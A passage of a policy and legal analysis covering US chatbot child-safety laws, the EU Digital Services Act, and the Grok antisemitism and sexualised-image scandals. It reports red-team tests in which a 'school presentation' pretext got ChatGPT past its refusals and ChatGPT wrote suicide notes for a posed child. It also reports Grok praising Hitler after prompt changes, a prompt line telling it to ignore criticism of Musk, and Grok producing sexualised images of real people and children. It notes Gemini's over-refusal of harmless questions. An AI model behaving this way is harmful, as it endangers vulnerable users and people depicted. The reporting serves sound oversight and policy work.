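Some states have gone further than California on crises. Several extend the protocol to eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate their response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number. These requirements are an improvement because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations.

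Several of the laws also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, as a character on Character.AI allegedly did with Sewell. Colorado's restrictions also cover other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

### Tests of how chatbots respond

A study published in August 2025 and led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers. None directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest-risk group, such as requests for statistics.

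Between the extremes, the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish low, medium and high risk. Overall, Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini would score well on a test that counted only dangerous answers, but its reluctance also kept harmless information from people who might have needed it. The study used single questions with no earlier conversation, so it couldn't show what happens after months of conversation. All three companies have since replaced the models.

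That same summer, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, extreme dieting or drugs. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they often got an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes for one of the invented children. The group then sent 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's API and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

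That percentage is a poor estimate of how often ordinary teenagers got harmful answers, because the group chose prompts likely to produce them and the interface lacked some of the ChatGPT app's protections. The conversations are stronger evidence that the safeguards were weak, because a 13-year-old could get past one by mentioning a school presentation, even if few would try.

Companion apps have done badly in tests too. In September 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversations between adults posing as children and 50 Character.AI characters. The testers counted 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes, and sexual content was the most common kind. The testers judged what was harmful themselves, and others might have judged differently, but the result would still be worrying unless most of the examples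 were rejected.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer users in crisis to help. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the failures occurred in conversations about suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and a loss of touch with reality. By then, California's SB 243 had required referrals for suicidal users for nine months. OpenAI could argue that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to make the right referral every time. A claimant would answer that the protocol has to include a notice whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's protocol requirement does not cover disordered eating unless it amounts to self-harm, though several other states include eating disorders.

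Parental alerts have also failed in testing. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four parent accounts linked to ChatGPT received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts is a very small sample, but if alerts worked 90% of the time and failed independently, two or more would fail in only about one in 20 such tests.

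### Industry exemptions

Before SB 243 passed, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce called it "overbroad" and "vague", and argued in a letter reported by Pluribus News that its definitions would burden general-purpose models. The objection has some merit, since a company whose chatbot mostly drafts emails and corrects code could have the same duties as one that sells virtual romantic partners. But a law that covered only chatbots sold as companions would exclude ChatGPT, which Adam Raine first used for schoolwork and which is at the centre of his parents' case.

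In other states, companies have tried to influence the wording of the laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares six similar bills and finds that all but Georgia's had an exemption for web applications that could cover popular chatbots made by companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited private lawsuits, and the most restrictive allowed enforcement only by the state attorney general. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) also reports that technology companies have sought exemptions for some of their key products.

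Some bereaved parents have opposed such bills. Lori Schott, whose daughter took her own life after seeing harmful content on social media, testified that Colorado's HB 26-1263 was "worse than doing nothing", according to *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* in the campaign newsletter slowtechrevolution. Opponents feared that the bill would lock in weak rules and reassure parents without protecting their children. Whether a weak law is worse than none depends largely on whether it blocks other claims. Families lose little if only the attorney general can enforce the statute but they can still sue for negligence, though they may lose such a case if obeying the statute is a complete defence.

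EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group, would protect users of every age, including the adults Mahari worried about. It would stop companies from using chat logs for targeted advertising and limit their use of personal data to make chatbots more manipulative. The limit on personal data addresses a cause of emotional dependence that a reminder every three hours does not.

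### The federal bills

Congress has considered several bills on chatbots and children. The toughest is Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved 22–0 on 30 April 2026. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute. Committee members acknowledged that the bill would struggle to become law.

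The CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to build "family accounts" through which parents could control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

The House passed a package of online child safety measures by a large majority on 29 June 2026, but the Senate had different versions of some of them (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). One dispute was over whether social media companies should owe their users a duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation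 Clears Panel*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal duty of care for chatbots. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it, and publish the results. The group notes that, by one count, large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also points out that teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards if the big companies behave well, and voluntary promises by OpenAI or Google can't prevent that. A duty of care is vague, but compulsory testing and published results would at least give courts specific evidence to examine.

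Ferguson would prefer that legislators get better evidence before acting, because the debate has relied on anecdotes and prominent cases. This is a good argument against banning companion chatbots, since nobody has shown how many teenagers they help or harm. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to test their products, because testing would produce the missing evidence.

### Overriding the states

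A federal law could also replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft was supposed to exempt state child safety laws, but that exemption might not cover all of SB 243, whose crisis protocol also protects adults. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

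In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A few days later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of real people and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

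The main argument for a single federal law is the cost of complying with different state laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without doing much for children. Many of the differences shown in the table are in strictness, so a company can often satisfy several states by following the most demanding rule everywhere, though this will be harder for small start-ups than for Google. States also learn from one another. Oregon's rule for users who keep talking about suicide addresses a problem that California had left open, and a federal law overriding the states in 2025 might have prevented Oregon's rule. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law imposing a federal duty or overriding the states' rules.

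### Age checks, free speech and privacy

To treat children differently, a company has to find out which users are children, and this affects adults too. In a Techdirt article on the House package, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that complicated rules with serious legal risks will push companies to check every user's age. One section of the package says that it shouldn't be read to require age verification, but Mullin thinks other parts would create the pressure anyway. This seems plausible, because a company that risks heavy penalties for missing one 15-year-old will accept inconveniencing some adults.

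The privacy objection to age checks is that they create sensitive records, which can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes over their age. Chat histories are even more revealing, and some might be sold in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for the app and its users' conversations, among other assets, on condition that the buyer can take them without asking users again. An adult who wants to discuss her depression with a chatbot may reasonably decide not to give such a company her driving licence.

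Defenders of age checks reply that a company doesn't need to keep the document, or even see it. It can estimate age from how an account is used and ask for proof only in doubtful cases. The phone could also pass on only an age bracket. California approved such a system in October 2025, in which the person setting up a device enters the user's age. This is much better for privacy, though a child who sets up their own phone can enter a false age.

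The free speech objection is strongest against outright bans. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have First Amendment rights too. The court's 2025 decision to let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites helps defend rules about sexual content, which states may keep from minors. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act, which would stop a 17-year-old from talking to an AI companion even about chess. Civil liberties groups consider the act's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. The act's supporters' best answer is that imitating a relationship is dangerous whatever the topic. A court may accept this if it regards companions as defective products, but probably won't if it regards their output as speech.

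Parental controls avoid a ban, but Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress deciding how families should supervise their children. Family accounts would also do little to help a teenager with a violent parent, and might put him in danger. On the other hand, Megan Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off Character.AI if the company had warned her about it, and she could hardly supervise something she didn't know was dangerous.

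Some of the most useful duties don't depend on the user's age. A company can refer every suicidal user to a crisis service and stop its chatbot from claiming to be human without asking anyone for a date of birth. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, bans chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

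## Grok's antisemitic posts and the EU Digital Services Act, from July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in some of its replies on Musk's social network X. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and everyone can read the reply. The American companion laws deal mainly with what a chatbot tells its own user rather than with public replies like these.

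### From "white genocide" to "MechaHitler"

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's system prompt that year. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that in February users found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had recently come from OpenAI. In mid-May Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

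On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company rewrote the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that by the morning of Tuesday 8 July users were complaining of a renewed tilt to the right.

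By then xAI had made a second change, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday that added old, discarded instructions to the ones Grok was already following. On Tuesday a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with insinuations about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would deal best with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in another reply it recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News found that Grok several times said it had misidentified the person behind the Steinberg account, then resumed the antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation. American legislators complained in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more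 than 100 times in an hour.

xAI noticed the posts that morning. At around 3 p.m. Pacific, a post from Grok called the earlier ones an "unacceptable error", and at 3:13 p.m. xAI switched @grok off, according to the copy of the company's statement in *groks instructies*. About an hour later the Grok account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. The update had been live for 16 hours. Even if xAI saw the first bad reply only at noon, it left the chatbot running for another three hours.

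### Which safeguards failed

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and blamed three of the old instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, but together they made Grok match whatever was already in the thread, including neo-Nazi posts. Microsoft's Tay had repeated strangers' words nine years earlier because of a function that echoed them. xAI got a similar result by asking for it in plain English.

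The system prompt was therefore the first layer to fail, but other layers should have caught the problem. A model with strong safety training doesn't praise Hitler just because it is prompted to be engaging. Musk partly conceded this on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". An output classifier should also have stopped the worst posts, since open praise of Hitler is among the easiest hate speech to detect. xAI's announcement that it was now blocking hate speech before publication suggests that it previously had no effective filter.

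xAI's testing also failed. The company said that it tests each new model, and the special prompt for @grok, before connecting them to X, but this change reached Grok through other code. The review of prompt changes that xAI had promised in May evidently didn't cover software that could add text to the prompt. Staffing may help explain these gaps. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

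The old instructions may not explain everything. heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* dates the first antisemitic posts to Monday, but the update didn't go live until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, German time. If heise is right, the weekend's changes to the public prompt probably contributed. xAI withdrew that prompt for a time, but on 15 July it brought back an earlier version that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The company evidently thought it could keep that instruction without causing more antisemitic posts.

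Deleting the posts didn't entirely remove them from Grok's reach either. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, has no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web and could answer with the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI adjusted the prompt again.

### Turkey, Poland and Brussels

Turkey acted first, when a criminal court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on 9 July for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes the order as part of a long history of censorship in Turkey, which had already blocked more than 200,000 web addresses. A later order covered Grok's entire X account. The news site Bianet reported that X had not carried it out, and that it would not have affected the separate Grok chat window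 inside X anyway. Turkey showed that a state can act against a chatbot's posts within a day, but its courts did so to protect the president from insults, and their grounds did not include the antisemitism that had caused outrage elsewhere.

Grok had sworn at Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, according to Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). On 9 July, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A Commission spokesman replied the next day that X had to assess the risks it posed, "including Grok", because Grok was part of the platform, according to Kroet's *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025).

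The Commission then moved slowly. It called xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July. On 19 September it sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. In November, after Grok produced more hateful output, the same spokesman called it "appalling" (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, Reuters). The Commission fined X €120 million that December, but for a misleading "verified" badge, a faulty advertising archive and obstructing researchers. It opened a formal case on Grok only in January 2026, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people.

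### Lawful in America, often criminal in Europe

American officials could do little more than write to Musk because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, including praise of Hitler, denial of the Holocaust, and remarks about Jewish surnames in general. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The government may also punish serious threats against particular people, and someone whom Grok falsely accused by name could sue for defamation.

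Judge Conway's doubts in the Garcia case about whether a chatbot's words are speech wouldn't have changed much, because an American prosecutor would still have needed a statute that forbids hateful output, and there was none. The government could have used its power as a customer, but *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) noted that the US military signed a contract with xAI the week after the posts.

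A 2008 EU law requires every member state to criminalise public incitement to hatred or violence against a group defined by race, religion or origin. States must also punish public denial or gross trivialisation of the Holocaust, at least where it is likely to incite hatred or violence. In Germany, Holocaust denial carries up to five years in prison, and glorifying Nazi rule in a way that offends the dignity of its victims carries up to three. A German who wrote some of Grok's posts would have risked prosecution.

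Criminal law is harder to apply to the company. These offences require intent, which courts don't recognise in a chatbot, and nobody has shown that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to recommend Hitler. Prosecutors can still investigate, and after Grok posted in French in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, the Paris prosecutor added the matter to an existing inquiry into X. In practice, European hate speech law matters mainly because it makes the posts illegal whether or not anyone is guilty of writing them, which is enough to give a platform duties under the DSA.

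### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA regulates intermediaries, services that transmit, store or help people find information supplied by others. It does not define hate speech. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so X may have to block a post in Germany that it can leave up in a country with a narrower ban.

Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content must give everyone an easy way to report illegal content. A proper notice includes the reasons the content is illegal and its exact location. The host must decide without undue delay and, if it removes or restricts the content, tell the person who posted it why. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it stays immune only if it acts quickly. National authorities cannot require a host to monitor everything its users post.

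This system, called notice and action, suits human users better than chatbots. When Grok repeats a trope 100 times in an hour, somebody has to report each post, and Grok can write another 100 while X's staff review the first batch. A notice can get a post taken down, but it can't make X correct the instructions that lead Grok to write such posts.

Under the DSA, the Commission can also designate a platform or search engine as "very large" and supervise it directly if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. X has had this status since 2023.

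Under Article 34, a very large service must assess the systemic risks arising from its design, operation and use. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that this duty extends to "related systems", including algorithmic ones. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

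Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found. For Grok, these could have included a hate speech classifier and a rule that nobody can change the chatbot's instructions by any route without testing the change. An outside auditor checks compliance once a year, but *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that the company chooses the auditor. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data to study systemic risks, and lets a wider group use data that is already public.

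The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, so even if the Commission had opened a case the same week as the July 2025 posts, a fine would probably not have come before 2027.

The DSA requires a company to find its own risks and respond sensibly. Regulators judge the result afterwards, without an equivalent of China's 90% pass mark. This approach makes the law flexible enough to cover a chatbot that hardly existed when legislators wrote it, but it also lets a company avoid the hardest questions, at least for a while, by leaving them out of its assessment.

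### Who supplied the post?

The DSA's definition of hosting covers the storage of information "provided by" a recipient of the service, meaning a user. It is unclear who provides a post by Grok. The person who tagged @grok supplied a question, and perhaps a hateful thread for it to imitate, but didn't write the answer. On one view, this makes Grok's posts X's own content, so the hosting immunity doesn't apply.

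X could reply that @grok is an account like any other, and that xAI is a company using it to post, much as a newspaper would. But the DSA removes a host's immunity when the user acts under the host's authority or control. Strictly speaking, xAI controlled X, because it was X's parent company. A court would still have good reason to reject a defence that depended on treating a platform's built-in chatbot as an independent user. No EU court has decided the point.

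Losing the immunity wouldn't make X liable automatically, because someone would still have to show that it had broken a national law, such as one on defamation or incitement. X would still have its duties on systemic risk even if it kept the immunity, because those duties cover the design and functioning of the whole service, regardless of who supplied a particular post. This is probably why the Commission's spokesman spoke in July about X's duty to assess risks and not about individual posts.

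### The assessments that left out Grok

X doesn't appear to have assessed that risk. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found no mention of Grok as a potential risk in X's three annual risk reports. She also studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have included it in the reports.

X's first assessment was due by late August 2023, before Grok launched that November, so omitting Grok from it would be excusable. Omitting Grok from a later report is much harder to defend, especially once Grok was posting publicly under its own name. Article 34 covers the risks a service creates, and a supplier's chatbot can create them as well as an in-house one, so X could not easily rely on the fact that xAI was a separate company until it bought X in March 2025.

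The reports also understated risks they did cover. One acknowledged that people who share CSAM try to evade controls, yet rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access. The Garante's case against Replika had the same weakness.

The Commission has punished inadequate risk assessments before. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) lists fines of €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress that July, both for poorly assessing the risk of illegal products. Leaving Grok out of an assessment altogether seems worse than underestimating a risk, such as how many unsafe toys a marketplace sells. However, the Commission would first have to establish that Grok belongs in the assessment, which X would certainly contest.

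### ChatGPT as a search engine

Grok came under the DSA's strictest rules because it was built into a social network. Standalone chatbots would have to qualify on other grounds, such as being a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT has been able to search the web since October 2024, and according to a preamble to the AI Act, a chatbot that does so can count as a search engine.

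OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. In the six months to March 2026 it averaged 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service so designated. It reasoned that ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web". OpenAI didn't contest the description. It has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

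Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that OpenAI would have benefited if the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, because the law on platforms rests on immunity for content that users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform would imply that its answers come from someone other than the company that provides it.

The search engine label may not settle the question of immunity, because the DSA does not specify which immunity, if any, search engines have. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are a kind of host because they store users' queries, and that ChatGPT is a mixture of search engine and platform because it also hosts custom chatbots made by its users. If they are right, OpenAI could claim the hosting immunity for a custom chatbot's instructions, which a user wrote, but would have a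 much weaker claim for ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI's own model generates.

#### Does the designation cover ordinary conversation?

Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries and answers the rest from what it learned in training. In an article Stan discusses, Politico's reporters interpret the designation as not covering most conversations that don't use web search. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could do more damage there.

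Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chats could be included because OpenAI has to assess its search engine's "related systems", and the chat function could be one. They acknowledge that the Commission has sometimes designated only part of an app, such as Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Inside Telecom's *Europe's Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*, would distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even when the answers began with a search.

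Barata's line between search and chat would be hard to draw in practice. ChatGPT starts searches automatically, so a single conversation can cross the line several times without the user noticing. The same model, with the same safety training, writes the answers on both sides. Snapchat's messages, by contrast, differ from its public posts because people write them privately to one another. This makes a fairly strong case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a related system.

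OpenAI could object that the Commission counted only search users and should therefore supervise only search. If every function that shared a model with the search engine were a related system, the word "search" would hardly limit what the Commission could supervise. A court might find this argument persuasive, because the legislators chose to regulate search engines and platforms, not all software that answers questions.

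Article 34 lists harm to mental well-being among the risks to assess, but someone who tells ChatGPT about wanting to die may never trigger a web search. On the narrow reading, OpenAI could study how its search results present suicide and ignore conversations like Adam Raine's. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the Commission could still examine how OpenAI trains and designs the underlying model, because this affects the search answers too. That would include safety training, but perhaps not a safeguard that works only in long personal conversations.

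Even the broad reading excludes companion apps that neither search the web nor let users publish content to others, however many users they have, because they are neither search engines nor platforms. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* predicts that the designation will matter to every assistant with live search, but the riskiest chatbots for lonely teenagers may be those without it.

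#### What OpenAI will have to show

From January, OpenAI must identify its systemic risks, reduce them and undergo a yearly audit. Some of the DSA's other duties don't fit chatbots well. A very large service that recommends content must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling its users. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory of past chats might satisfy this, but ChatGPT would still use whatever the user had revealed earlier in the same conversation, such as an illness or a political opinion.

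OpenAI must also publish an archive of its advertisements, which it began showing in ChatGPT in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply hints about which conversations their products may be relevant to. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints because they could reveal whether a company had asked for its advertisements to appear in conversations where people describe their symptoms. OpenAI may answer that the law requires it to disclose only which groups of people an advertisement targets, and that the hints describe conversations rather than groups of people.

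Researchers will find ChatGPT harder to study than X. Grok's posts in July 2025 were public, so journalists and campaigners could document them within hours. Nearly all of ChatGPT's output is in private chats, so the right to use publicly accessible data gives outsiders little. Approved researchers can ask for internal data, but they have to show that their project concerns a systemic risk of the designated service. OpenAI could therefore raise the dispute over ordinary conversation again with each application.

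## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban on nudification, from January 2026

Grok's next scandal was also public, so outsiders could count the images. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people. A user could reply to someone's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the person pictured might well see it. AFP, in a story carried by LexisNexis, quotes two typical prompts, "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes."

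Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok edited an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, to put her in a bikini. Grok also accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting CSAM, found that people had used the standalone Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

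X first blamed its users, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January it limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Card payments made users easier to trace but didn't stop subscribers from using Grok to digitally undress people they knew.

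On 14 January, X added technical restrictions that banned edits putting real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone app was reportedly still undressing people in images.

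### How many images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 9 January. According to Red Hot Cyber, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then rated each image for photorealism, sexualised content and the apparent age of the people in it.

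The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 101 of these appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so the group estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

The larger number would vary by only about 1% from sample to sample. The smaller one would vary more because it is based on just 101 images. The 95% range for that count is about 82 to 123, or 19,000 to 28,000 after scaling up.

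The model's mistakes add further error to the estimate. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 95%. Staff checked every flagged image of a child by hand, which removed false alarms but couldn't recover images the model had missed. If the model missed one in ten, the estimate should be about 26,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, and some people who looked 16 may have been 19.

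The total is also not a count of victims, because the group didn't assess whether the people pictured had consented, and some users may have made bikini images of themselves. Vergnolle's claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images is too strong, because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised picture of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition of CSAM.

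Two other studies suggest that the scale is right. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for the research group AI Forensics. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% of them showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The 2% is four times the other group's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that weren't sexual. Even if the total were 19,000, Grok would have produced more than 1,700 sexualised images of children a day.

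### The regulators' cases

Authorities in several countries opened cases under laws already in force. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the data protection cases as of May 2026.

| Authority | Legal basis | Action | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened a case against X on 12 January and narrowed it on 14 October | Open, with no provisional decision by mid-October |
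| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Opened a case against X in January | Open on 3 December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Opened an inquiry into X in February | Open in May |
| UK Information Commissioner | UK data protection law | Opened an investigation in February | Open in May |
| Italian Garante | GDPR | Issued a warning in January | Warning only, as of May |
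| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Added the images to an existing inquiry and searched X's Paris office in February | Open in March |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National internet laws | Blocked Grok in January | Blocks lifted by early February |

The Asian governments that blocked Grok got the quickest results. They restored access after X promised safeguards. Luka had similarly offered concessions while Replika was offline in Italy.

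Ofcom's case shows how a broad law can still leave a gap. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so it could pursue X as a social network but not xAI. It then ran a behavioural audit, using its own accounts and devices to see what X and Grok would show its researchers.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains why the regulator narrowed its case. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, but this wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints about it. The decision was sensible because illegal content includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images,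 the main issues in the Grok affair.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must publish a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious, continuing cases it can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

Data protection law fits this failure much better than it fitted Replika's. A fake nude of an identifiable woman is personal data about her, so an authority can object to its creation as well as its spread. The Irish inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built safeguards into the product and assessed its impact beforehand. The Garante had already argued in December 2025 that deepfakes may also need to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data.

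The French case is the only one in the table that could lead to a criminal conviction. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, though they had not charged him with this. If they could prove it, they would have evidence of intent, which nobody has found for Grok's antisemitic posts.

### Tests after the restrictions

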